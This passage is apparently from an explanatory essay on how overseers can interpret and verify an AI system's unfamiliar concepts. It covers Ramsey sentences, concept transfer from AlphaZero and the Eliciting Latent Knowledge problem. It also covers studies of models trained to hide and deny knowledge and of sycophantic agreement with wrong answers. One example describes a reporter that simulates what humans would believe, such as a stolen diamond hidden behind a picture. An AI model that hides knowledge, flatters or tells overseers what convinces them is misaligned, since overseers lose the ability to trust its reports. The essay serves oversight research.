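If *p* were 1%, the chance of 300 agreements and no disagreements would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it would be lower still if *p* were higher. She can therefore be 95% confident that the systems disagree on fewer than about 1% of such districts. As a rule of thumb, *n* agreements and no disagreements give a limit of about 3/*n*, so 3,000 agreements would lower it to 0.1%. A single disagreement would raise the limit for 300 districts to about 1.6%.

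The result is weaker evidence about the gloobish districts, which she cares about most. If 12% of districts are gloobish, the sample contains about 36 of them. Even with complete agreement on those 36, the systems could disagree about up to 8% of all gloobish districts. She could lower that limit by choosing a second sample entirely from districts that the agency's system calls gloobish.

Unusual districts are harder to deal with. Suppose one district in 1,000 is on a small island, and the two systems disagree about every such district. A random sample of 300 has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of missing them all. The overseer can deliberately add islands, mining towns and districts with very few people to the test. But she doesn't know what makes a district gloobish, so she can't tell which differences between districts matter. Her calculation also covers only districts like those she sampled.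 If the agency fits filters everywhere, it will create a kind of district that was rare or absent when she ran the test.

Agreement is also weak evidence against errors that the systems share. Suppose each system is wrong about 5% of districts. If their errors were independent, exactly one of them would be wrong, and they would therefore disagree, in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of districts. Three hundred agreements in a row would then be practically impossible. But if both had learned from the same hospital records, and some hospitals had recorded deaths under the wrong district, they could make the same mistakes and never disagree. The overseer should therefore prefer a second system with a different developer and different data. Even then, the two systems could agree about a word that stands for nothing, as chemists once did about "phlogiston".

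So the test is better at finding differences in meaning than at ruling them out. Ten disagreements would show that at least one system was making mistakes or that the two were using the word differently. Three hundred agreements show that the words apply to nearly the same ordinary districts, but the words might still stand for different properties that usually occur together.

### Finding the nearest human words

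If the word passes these tests, the overseer will want to know more about what it stands for. Cappelen and Dever propose "bridging", or connecting the system's content to human content that is similar but not identical.

One kind of bridge relies on similarity. Gottlob Frege thought two people probably never attach exactly the same sense to a name, yet they communicate well enough if their senses are similar. The overseer might find that "has old water mains and a high water table" is true of 108 of the 120 gloobish districts and 22 of the other 880. If she used this phrase instead of "gloobish", she would be wrong about 12 + 22 = 34 districts out of 1,000. That might be good enough for a newspaper report but not for distributing filters, because the 12 districts she missed could be the ones where filters save the most lives.

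The other kind relies on overlap. A verbal description can capture part of what a painting shows, such as a woman reading a letter, and leave out the rest. If being coastal is part of what "gloobish" means, someone who understands only that part understands something true about every gloobish district. A phrase that is only similar in meaning gives no such guarantee, since a gloobish district may lack old mains. Overlap can also occur when the system's concept is cruder than ours. If a system had one word for both rivers and canals, we could easily understand the word, but the system could not specify which of the two it was referring to.

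Cappelen and Dever hope to connect an AI system's contents with ours even where the two have no obvious similarity or overlap. David Lewis thought the content of "I am hungry" is a property, being hungry, which the speaker ascribes to himself. Other philosophers think its content is a proposition about the speaker, which is true or false. Neither side can strictly translate the other's contents. But whenever a speaker ascribes a property to himself, there is a corresponding proposition that he has it, so the two sides can still follow each other. Cappelen and Dever call this "communication*" because it resembles communication but isn't quite the same. To find such a correspondence for an AI system, they would look for human contents that play the same role for us as the system's contents play for it.

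A familiar label can make a concept seem better understood than it is. Researchers at OpenAI gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a single unit in a neural network whose activity tracked how positive or negative a text was. In their paper on the need for new vocabulary, Hewitt and colleagues say they would prefer a label like "sentiment" with a subscript *M* for "machine", as a reminder that the network's concept probably differs from ours in systematic ways. For the same reason, the overseer should keep the word "gloobish" in her reports even after finding a phrase that matches it 97% of the time.

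### Asking a model what a new word means

The overseer could also ask the system to explain the word. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works by teaching a model new words whose meanings the researchers already knew.

The researchers used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. A language model represents each token in its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding. They added a token for the new word and initially gave it the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single". They asked the model ordinary questions, each followed by the request "Give me a ~ answer", with the new word in place of the tilde. Each question was paired with an answer that showed the intended concept, such as a one-sentence answer, and one of the model's usual answers for contrast. Training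 changed only the new word's embedding, to make the first kind of answer more likely.

They taught it seven words in this way, using 2,100 examples for each, and tested them on 100 other questions. To measure success, they calculated how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples each word had closed:

gap closed = (score with the new word − usual score) ÷ (score of training examples − usual score)

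For example, the model's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the one-sentence concept averaged 1.2. The new word shortened answers to about two sentences, closing 98% of this gap.

They then asked the model what the new words meant, sometimes by requesting synonyms. They also gave it twelve prompts, such as one asking it to describe answers of this kind, and had a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, turn the replies into a single instruction. The first model had never seen a definition of any of the words, yet it described the one for deliberately wrong answers as "a digital shrug" and mentioned incomplete and incoherent replies.

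A description like this could be a lucky guess or an invention, so Hewitt and colleagues tested it with a method they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the request with the description and measured whether the model behaved the same way. The table gives the percentage of the gap closed. A figure above 100 means the effect was stronger than in the training examples.

| What the new word meant | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
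|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answer | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Short answer | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Long answer | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Flattering answer | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal to answer | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answer | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Answer that overuses "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

Long descriptions often worked nearly as well as the words themselves. The main exception was the description of the word for overusing "like", which closed only 32% of the gap. It mentioned using "like" as a filler, but it also specified a solitary, introspective and slightly awkward tone.

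Some of the synonyms that worked make no sense to people. Hewitt and colleagues call these "machine-only synonyms". When they asked Gemma about a new word that they had trained to produce one-sentence answers, it listed "lack" among the synonyms and wrongly said the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". They then asked an unmodified Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never encountered the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. A request for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu got little more than a list of ingredients and the instruction "Repeat". Similarly, asking for an "unrivaled" answer made Gemma more flattering.

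The substitution test therefore shows whether a description works on a machine, but a description that passes can still mislead every person who reads it. Someone who learned that the new word meant "lack" would be unlikely to guess that it concerned length. An overseer who asked the system to explain "gloobish" should also test the explanation on people. She could give it to five colleagues and to another AI system that has never encountered the word, and ask them to sort 100 new districts. If the other system sorted the districts correctly and her colleagues did no better than chance, the explanation would be a machine-only synonym.

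In most of the experiments, the researchers were teaching the model human concepts such as flattery and brevity. The overseer is trying to learn the system's concept, so she can't compare its explanation with a meaning she already knows. One later experiment comes closer to her situation. The researchers trained a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Few people could recognise such answers by reading them. With the new word, Gemma produced them 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers put a few examples in the request instead. But the researchers could still define this concept in one sentence and measure it, which nobody can do for "gloobish".

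### Learning a concept from examples

People learn many words from examples without a definition, as a child learns "dog" from seeing dogs. Cappelen and Dever suggest that people might learn an alien category this way, from instances that the system points out. The best evidence that this can work comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

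They began by looking for patterns in how AlphaZero chooses its moves. It compares many possible continuations of a game and prefers some to others. For each position along the way, a layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, *z*. A concept, in their study, is a list of weights *v*. Multiplying each number in *z* by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, *v* · *z*, for how strongly the concept is present. The researchers looked for weights that satisfied

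*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t*

where *z*⁺ comes from the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and *z*⁻ from a worse one. They reversed the inequality for plans that aim to avoid something. Of all the weights that fitted, they chose those with the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of the weights at zero and keep the concept simple.

This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that fitted only one position. To find more advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could help another player. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time on positions involving the concept. They trained the pupil on some of these positions and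 tested it on others. It improved more than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The last filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in games between human players. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

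Each grandmaster then studied three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept without help. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no name or description of the concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
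| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first uses the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats it to that square. This seemingly pointless detour exposes Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the last four, and called one of the ideas useful but "not natural".

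Schut and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept. With only four puzzles per concept at each stage, a grandmaster's score could easily rise or fall by one through luck or because some puzzles were harder than others. The researchers acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions might simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. A second group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to rule this out, but the researchers made that comparison only for the artificial pupil.

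### New concepts and unlearnable ones

The chess study gives some reason to think that people can learn from a machine an idea that nobody has put into words. But the ideas may not have been alien. Schut and colleagues say that the ideas often combined familiar chess concepts in ways that go against the usual principles. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. A new combination of concepts that people already have is within their conceptual repertoire, even if no one has thought of it before. The novelty filter could not distinguish such combinations from alien ideas, because it compared AlphaZero's concepts with the games people had played, not with everything people could think.

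The researchers also chose concepts that were easy to teach, so their results are weak evidence of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. We can't assume the discarded candidates were unlearnable, since many were familiar ideas or applied to a single position.

Other work on chess suggests that stronger play may rely on representations that human concepts fit less well. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different model that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, whose representations they describe as alien. The model may instead compute who controls the centre early on, use the result and then discard it. The deeper layers might then contain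 something that people could understand but that the researchers had not looked for.

The grandmasters also had advantages that the overseer lacks. They could play through AlphaZero's continuations move by move and see how a strange move led to a better position. The overseer sees only that a district is gloobish, and she may have to wait years to find out how many of its people die young. She would also start without anything like a grandmaster's expertise.

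She could still try to learn the word. Each month, the system could show her 200 districts with its verdicts and then test her on 100 new ones. Half of the test districts should be gloobish, because in a random sample she could be right 88% of the time just by calling every district "not gloobish". If her score began at 50, rose to 64 by the third month and then stayed there for a year, that would show she had stopped learning from this kind of teaching, though another teacher or better examples might still help her. She should also check what she had learned. If someone who looked only at the age of the water mains also scored 64, she would probably have learned to recognise old mains rather than gloobishness.

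## Drawing out what the claim implies in familiar terms

An overseer who has stopped improving at spotting gloobish districts can still ask what would follow if the system were right. Some of the consequences will be about things she understands, such as deaths, filters and flashing lights. A familiar-term consequence is a statement that follows from the system's claim and uses only concepts the overseer has. Philosophers of science developed a method for finding such consequences long before anyone wanted to use it for AI, because physicists also introduce words that nobody can define in advance.

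### Replacing the word with "some property"

In 1929 Frank Ramsey suggested that a scientific theory could be stated without its new words. Suppose a detective announces that Jack the Ripper committed three murders and owned a surgeon's knife. Someone who has never heard the name can restate this as "somebody committed three murders and owned a surgeon's knife" and search for suspects just as well. David Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) applies the method to any theory that introduces new terms. The old words can be any that people understood before the theory, including words like "life expectancy" and "because" that don't describe things anyone can observe.

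For any district *d* in the study, let *R*(*d*) mean that the red light flashes at *d*, *F*(*d*) that *d* filters its water, *L*(*d*) that *d* loses at least two years of life expectancy, and *G*(*d*) that *d* is gloobish. The system has made three claims:

1. For every *d*, *R*(*d*) if and only if *G*(*d*).
2. For every *d*, if *G*(*d*) and not *F*(*d*), then *L*(*d*).
3. *G*(14).

To get what philosophers call the Ramsey sentence, we join the claims together, replace *G* with a variable *X*, and say that some property fits:

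∃*X* [ ∀*d* (*R*(*d*) ↔ *X*(*d*)) ∧ ∀*d* ((*X*(*d*) ∧ ¬*F*(*d*)) → *L*(*d*)) ∧ *X*(14) ]

In words that the overseer understands, there is some property such that the light flashes at exactly the districts that have it, any district that has it and doesn't filter its water loses at least two years, and district 14 has it.

She can now draw conclusions. District 14 has the property, whatever it is, so the light flashes there. Every district where the light flashes has the property, so every such district that doesn't filter its water loses at least two years:

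*R*(14)

∀*d* ((*R*(*d*) ∧ ¬*F*(*d*)) → *L*(*d*))

It follows that district 14 either filters its water or loses at least two years.

She can still draw all of these conclusions after dropping the word. Lewis notes that a theory and its Ramsey sentence imply exactly the same sentences in the old vocabulary. If she can prove something about lights and filters from the three claims, her proof uses only what the claims state about *G*, so it also works for *X*.

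The light flashes at 120 districts. Suppose 30 of them filter their water and 90 don't. If the system is right, all 90 lose at least two years. If 4 of those 90 don't, at least one of the system's claims is false, though she can't tell which. The light may have flashed at those 4 districts even though they aren't gloobish, or gloobishness may be less deadly than the system reported.

Writing the claims out also shows that "Gloobish districts lose two years unless they filter their water" covers only districts without filters. A reader could take the English sentence as a reason to buy filters, but the formalised claim would still be true if the 30 districts with filters lost just as many years. Before buying any, the overseer should ask the system whether it also claims that filters prevent the loss. If it does, she can check that claim against the 30 districts that already have them.

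### What the word would then mean

The Ramsey sentence doesn't contain "gloobish", so it can't specify what the word means. Rudolf Carnap added a second sentence that does: if any property fits the description, then gloobishness fits it. This Carnap sentence implies nothing about lights or deaths beyond truths of logic, so no death record could count against it. Together, the two sentences are equivalent to the original claims. *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'* explains that he was trying to separate a theory's factual claims about the world from statements that are true merely because of how scientists use their words, and that for a while he had seen no satisfactory way to do this for theoretical terms.

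Lewis wanted a full definition. He proposed that a new term names the one thing that fits the theory, so "gloobishness" would mean "the property *X* such that the light flashes at exactly the districts that have *X*", and so on through the other claims. If nothing fits, the word names nothing, as with "phlogiston", although Lewis allowed that a near fit might do. If several things fit, Carnap's sentence implies that the word names one of them but doesn't settle which. Lewis held in 1970 that then too the word names nothing and the theory is false. He thought scientists could reasonably hope that only one thing would fit.

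The overseer can't share that hope, because the claims fix only the extension of "gloobish" in the study, and countless properties have that same extension. On Lewis's 1970 view, "gloobishness" would therefore name nothing, even if every district without filters died when predicted. But in 1984 he allowed that a word with two equally good candidates could refer to both indeterminately.

A stronger theory would leave fewer candidates. The system could add claims about how gloobishness spreads or what removes it, but each added claim would make it more likely that no candidate fits.

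### Newman's objection

Being on the list of districts where the light flashed is one property that fits the description. The light flashes at exactly the districts on the list, and district 14 is one of them. If every district without filters where the light flashes loses at least two years, so does every listed district without filters. So whenever the consequences in familiar terms are true, the Ramsey sentence is also true, and no property other than being on the list is needed to make it true.

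The mathematician Max Newman raised the general form of this objection in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. If someone claims to have discovered that some relation ranks five coins from first to fifth, that is no discovery, because anyone can write the coins down in a list. Ketland's *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* sets out the proof for any structure. The proof pairs each item in the structure with a different object in the world, and counts two objects as related whenever the items paired with them are. This works as long as there are enough objects.

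Ketland also proves that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the theory has a model that gets all the observable facts right and has the right number of unobservable objects. The result, which Ketland calls "physics without physics", is that the Ramsey sentence of a theory of electrons would add little to the theory's observable predictions beyond how many unobservable objects there are.

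Newman's objection matters to the overseer because the consequences stated in familiar terms can all be true while the system is wrong about what it has found. Suppose the system reports that gloobishness causes early deaths, but its light responds to medicines that people buy once they are ill. The light would then flash in places where people die young, and all the consequences would hold, even though the purchases are a result of the illness. An agency that spent its budget on removing whatever the light detects might therefore close the pharmacies.

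The force of the objection depends on which words we replace. Ketland replaces every predicate that connects observable things with unobservable ones, and notes that he has found no explicit discussion of whether this is right. Lewis would keep such words if people already understood them. He thinks "is bigger than", for example, means the same thing whether we apply it to tables or to atoms. Keeping these words makes a theory much harder to satisfy by accident.

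The overseer can use Lewis's point by asking for claims that contain "because". Suppose the system claims that the light flashes at each district because the district is gloobish, and that people there die young because it is gloobish. "Gloobish" can then no longer mean being on the list, since being on a list doesn't kill anyone. The medicines don't fit either. But she now has to check claims about causes, and counting deaths in the 90 districts won't be enough. She could choose 45 of them at random, fit filters there, and compare lifespans with the other 45. She would learn whether filters help, but not whether the system has correctly identified the cause.

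In *Ramsification and Inductive Inference*, Raatikainen makes a different objection, that replacing theoretical terms may destroy the inductive support connecting a theory with observations. For example, a doctor who knows that two patients have the same disease and finds a rash on one will look for it on the other. She would have no reason to look if she knew only that both patients were on some list.

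### Lewis's reply and its cost

In the 1970s and 1980s Hilary Putnam applied an argument like Newman's to all of language. If our words stand for whatever makes our best theory true, almost any theory will be true, because there is almost always some way to match its words with things in the world. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credits Newman with having anticipated the argument, and replies that most collections of things aren't fit for words to refer to. The coffee in his cup, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, for example, have nothing in common that would make them a natural kind. Only an "elite minority" of collections follow real similarities and differences in nature. Lewis took the idea from G. H. Merrill, but made naturalness a matter of degree. From most to least natural, he ranks the silver things, the metal things, the green things and the grue things. For Lewis, a good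 interpretation of a language balances naturalness against making the speakers' theory true.

*Against Magnetism*, a 2013 paper, denies there is any evidence that Lewis ever held this view of meaning, but the reply is worth considering whoever held it. If we apply it to the 120 districts, the Ramsey sentence means that some *natural* property fits the description. Being on the list is then a poor candidate for that property unless the listed districts really have something in common.

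The overseer now needs to know whether the factor is natural. Lewis uses "natural" to mean objectively similar, and the overseer could easily miss such similarity. To people, the patients, birds and weather system in Cappelen and Dever's story look as miscellaneous as the coffee, the sparrow and the shoe. She could check naturalness if it meant "similar as far as people can tell", but then no alien concept would ever pass. The system could assure her that the factor is natural, but she would have to take that claim on trust too.

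She does have some indirect evidence. Things that share a natural property tend to be alike in other ways, just as pieces of silver share both a colour and a melting point. If the 120 districts had similar rates of asthma, similar insects and similar trouble with their concrete, and none of this was in the system's data, she would have some reason to think the light tracks a real similarity. If they had nothing in common but early deaths, the list would remain a serious candidate.

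### The guarded diamond

The method so far covers only what the system has claimed, but a system may also have information that it never reports. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, calls this information latent knowledge and discusses how to get at it. The report describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and many moving parts, and an AI system operates them. One component, the predictor, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to them.

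Some of these actions will be too complicated for people to follow. One sequence might keep thieves out, while another might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The two predicted videos look the same, so people approve of both. But the predictor must somehow have taken account of the picture to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft.

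Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a second component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it went on answering correctly in cases where they aren't. They might end up with either of two reporters:

- A direct translator works out from the predictor's calculations where the diamond is, and answers accordingly.
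- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that answer.

When the thief leaves a picture, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". In the simple cases, people can tell where the diamond is, so both reporters give the same answers. Training adjusts a system only to match the answers people supplied, so it does not favor the direct translator. Mistakes in the training data favor the human simulator. If people label 10,000 videos and get 20 wrong, the direct translator matches 9,980 of the labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 10,000.

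This resembles Newman's objection, in which a bare list satisfied every consequence the overseer could check. A reporter that only imitates people likewise gives an acceptable answer to every question they can mark. More questions of the same kind would not help in either case.

Christiano and colleagues tested ideas by having a "builder" propose a training method and a "breaker" describe a possible world where it would fail. The table shows some of the results.

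| Proposed remedy | How it could still fail |
|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool the onlookers, and labels the videos | The reporter simulates a cleverer onlooker who still has only human concepts |
| AI assistants first teach people more science | Training may find patterns that science could reach only with far more computation |
| People adopt whatever model of the world predicts best | That model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" |
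| Training favours the simplest reporter | Translating a very large predictor may be more complicated than simulating a person |
| Training favours the fastest reporter | Simulating a person may be quicker than translating |
| People look for inconsistencies between answers about different situations | The reporter may produce answers that merely look consistent to people |

A remedy was rejected if it failed in even one imagined world. This standard is severe, because a rejected remedy could still work on every system anyone builds. Christiano and colleagues thought the last two remedies might be improved, and in 2021 Christiano gave about a 50% chance that the problem could be solved even in the worst case.

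The Alignment Research Center later gave prizes for new proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes one that considers pairs of worlds with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn the reward by changing its answers based on something irrelevant, such as which door the thief used.

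### When the system's concepts don't match ours

*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map an AI system's model of the world onto a person's. Sometimes the mapping is easy. For example, a predictor might record what is at each point in space without separately recording where the diamond is. The reporter then only has to search the points for the diamond and check whether its location counts as "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" or "out of the country".

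A predictor that works in terms of atoms or fields would need a longer translation. One that forecasts society from patterns in the spread of ideas might never represent what any individual wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about models whose workings people wouldn't recognise as concepts.

Christiano and colleagues want the system to answer questions correctly, not to explain such concepts. Their goal, which they call narrow elicitation, covers only questions that people can already ask and that have clear answers. In one of their examples, people think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while the AI system's model contains viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party because they infected one another, the system should answer that miasma was present, because that is the people's word for whatever makes illness spread in this way. If someone poisoned the guests, it should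 answer that miasma was not the cause. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy here because the people's theory is so poor.

They limited themselves in this way for two reasons. First, they could recognise failure, because a reporter that says a stolen diamond is still in the vault is plainly wrong. Second, they thought narrow answers might be enough for safety. If people can find out whether they are really alive, healthy and free to think, they can leave harder questions about what they want to their wiser future selves.

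For the overseer, this means asking "Will people in district 14 live longer if we fit filters?" instead of "Is district 14 gloobish?" She understands the new question and can act on the answer without using the word "gloobish". She still has to find out whether the system's answer reflects what its calculations imply or what she would find convincing.

### Familiar questions that nobody can check

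The answer to a question may be impossible to check even when the question uses familiar words. Christiano calls many such answers "inaccessible information". Suppose a model predicts what Alice will say. That information is accessible because we can wait and see whether she says it. The model may rely on a detailed representation of what she is thinking, but we can't compare that representation with her thoughts. Information we can't check is still accessible if a model trained on information we can check also learns to provide it without further training. For example, a model trained to predict tomorrow's weather might also predict next month's. Information is inaccessible if we can't get it by checking, by this kind of generalization, or by combining the two.

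The question "Is Alice happy?" is familiar, but its answer may be inaccessible. So may the answer to how much money a company really has, as opposed to what its bank statement shows. If developers train a model to answer such questions, it may learn to give whichever answer its trainers will score highest, much as a human simulator does.

People could rely only on information they can check, but Christiano thinks they would lose out to competitors who also used information they couldn't check. He compares them to a company that decides everything by running quick experiments on things it can measure. The company would use up its customers' goodwill and let its software decay, because neither loss would show up in the results. A health agency that judged filters by the number installed would make the same kind of mistake.

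### What later tests have found

Researchers have since shown that models often contain correct answers that they don't give. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews several such results, including a 2024 study that used simple mathematical probes on "quirky" models to recover correct answers from their internal activity even when the answers they gave were wrong. *MechELK* (2026) describes a three-stage method that locates parts of the model that seem to carry the relevant information, changes them to test whether they affect the answer, and then adjusts the model's activity to bring the information out. The method identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was incorrect or evasive.

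Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's sex when asked. The most effective way to elicit the secret was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model complete it, which required no access to the model's internal workings.

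Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to change what models learn from fallible judges. They gave a small language model one-digit addition problems, each with a user's answer that might be wrong, and trained it to say whether the answer was right. The reward depended on a number *s*, which stood for how easily the judge could be swayed:

| | User's answer is right | User's answer is wrong |
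|---|---|---|
| Model says it is right | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | *s* |
| Model says it is wrong | 0 | 1 |

If *s* is 1.2, the model gets more reward for agreeing with a wrong answer than for correcting it. During training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the model saw a label showing how suggestible the judge was. In the test, the label described a judge who couldn't be swayed at all, a kind of judge the model had never seen in training.

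Models trained without labels had a false-agreement rate of 47.9% and judged 51.5% of answers correctly. With labels, false agreement fell to 21.6% and accuracy rose to 73.8%. Random labels didn't help, so the improvement didn't come just from adding text to the prompt. But these figures are averages over nine training runs, and in three of them the model failed to learn the lesson.

In their other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles, labelled by slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the training articles had no labels. The labels offset only part of the harm from the training, since the original model, which had never seen the slanted articles, scored 82.0%, though it refused to answer more often.

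These results give some grounds for optimism about questions like the one about the diamond, but they are weaker evidence about district 14. Researchers have to know the right answer to score such a test, so they choose facts like sums and the sex of a user. A model that learned to imitate a very careful person's answers would do well on all of these tests, but could still fail when the right answer depended on something no person would think of. None of these experiments used a model whose concepts were known to differ from people's in the way that worried Christiano and colleagues.

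### Harms that show too late

Even a perfectly honest reporter would leave some dangers unmentioned. Christiano and colleagues imagine that someone has filled Bob's brain with tiny machines. If Alice asks him for the capital of France and the machines make him say "Paris", a reporter that says he answered from what he learned at school is wrong. But if she asks for a random number and the machines make him say "7", then under narrow elicitation the reporter may answer that it was chance, because people have no better explanation of their own for why someone picks 7 and the reporter doesn't have to supply one.

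Someone could exploit this. In another example from Christiano and colleagues, a man watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer chose for him, and five years later he devotes his life to making paperclips. On any day in between, he could have asked whether he was safe, well fed and thinking clearly, and nothing in the answers would have alarmed him. They suggest comparing him with the versions of himself who saw other advertisements he would have been equally willing to watch. If almost none of those versions cared about paperclips, something has probably gone wrong, even if nobody can say how.

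But the unusual outcome is sometimes the good one. Suppose people could live in any of 100 mixtures of gases that all seem equally breathable, but 99 of them slowly drive people mad over many years. Most of the possible versions of a person would go mad, so staying sane would be the unusual outcome in the comparison. Christiano and colleagues answer that an AI system should, where it can, keep people in conditions like those they are adapted to. They see this more as a general problem of rapid technological change than as a problem with AI in particular.

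Filters could do harm in the same way. Suppose they prevent the early deaths but also remove something from the water that children need, and the effects appear only when those children reach sixty. The overseer could ask each year whether infant deaths had risen, whether the schools were full and whether people felt well, and she would get true and reassuring answers. She could also ask, in equally familiar words, how long today's newborns will live. But by the time death records could show that the answer was wrong, a generation would have grown up on filtered water.

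## Checking the claim by proof

Few overseers could wait sixty years for death records to confirm a claim. In mathematics, people can often check an answer immediately, even if they could never have found it themselves. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,633 takes most people a while, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 works. Some claims have no short answer like this. A weak checker can still test many of them by questioning a much stronger prover, whom she doesn't need to trust.

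### Questioning a stronger prover

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, like a map of towns and roads. Mathematicians treat two graphs as the same if relabelling the points of one gives the other. A prover can show that two graphs are the same by producing the relabelling. Showing that they differ is harder, because the checker would have to rule out every relabelling, and with 50 points there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ of them.

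In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way around this. The checker has two graphs, *A* and *B*, and the prover claims that they differ. In each round:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose *A* or *B*.
2. She shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover has to answer which graph she started with.

If the graphs differ, the shuffled graph matches only one of them, and a powerful enough prover can always work out which. If they are the same, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. Twenty correct answers are therefore excellent evidence that the graphs differ, although they don't show the checker how.

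Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. This means that a checker with a modest amount of time can check the answer to any yes-or-no problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, however long the computer took, and that she can check no other problems this way. "Modest" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One problem that can be checked this way is whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

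The proof relies on a way of reducing a claim about a huge number of cases to a claim about one. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that "*x* or *y*" is true for all four combinations of truth values, when it is true for only three. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the formula

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*

equals 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, so adding up its four values gives the count. The checker asks for a formula in *x* alone that adds up the cases for *y*. The correct formula is *x* + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover needs a total of 4 and so has to send a different formula, such as 2*x* + 1.

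These two formulas agree only at *x* = 0. The checker now picks a random value of *x*, say 7. The prover's formula gives 15 there and the correct one gives 8, so the prover must defend a new false claim, that *p*(7, 0) + *p*(7, 1) = 15. It sends 10 − 5*y*, whose values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 add up to 15. The checker picks *y* = 3, where this formula gives −5. She works out for herself that *p*(7, 3) is −11, so the prover fails the check.

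With 100 variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations but only 100 rounds. A false claim goes undetected only if one of the checker's random numbers is a point where a false formula agrees with the correct one. Two different formulas of degree *d* (the highest power in them) agree at most at *d* points. If *d* is 300 and the checker chooses from about 10¹² numbers, the chance of missing a false claim is at most 100 × 300 ÷ 10¹², or 3 in 100 million.

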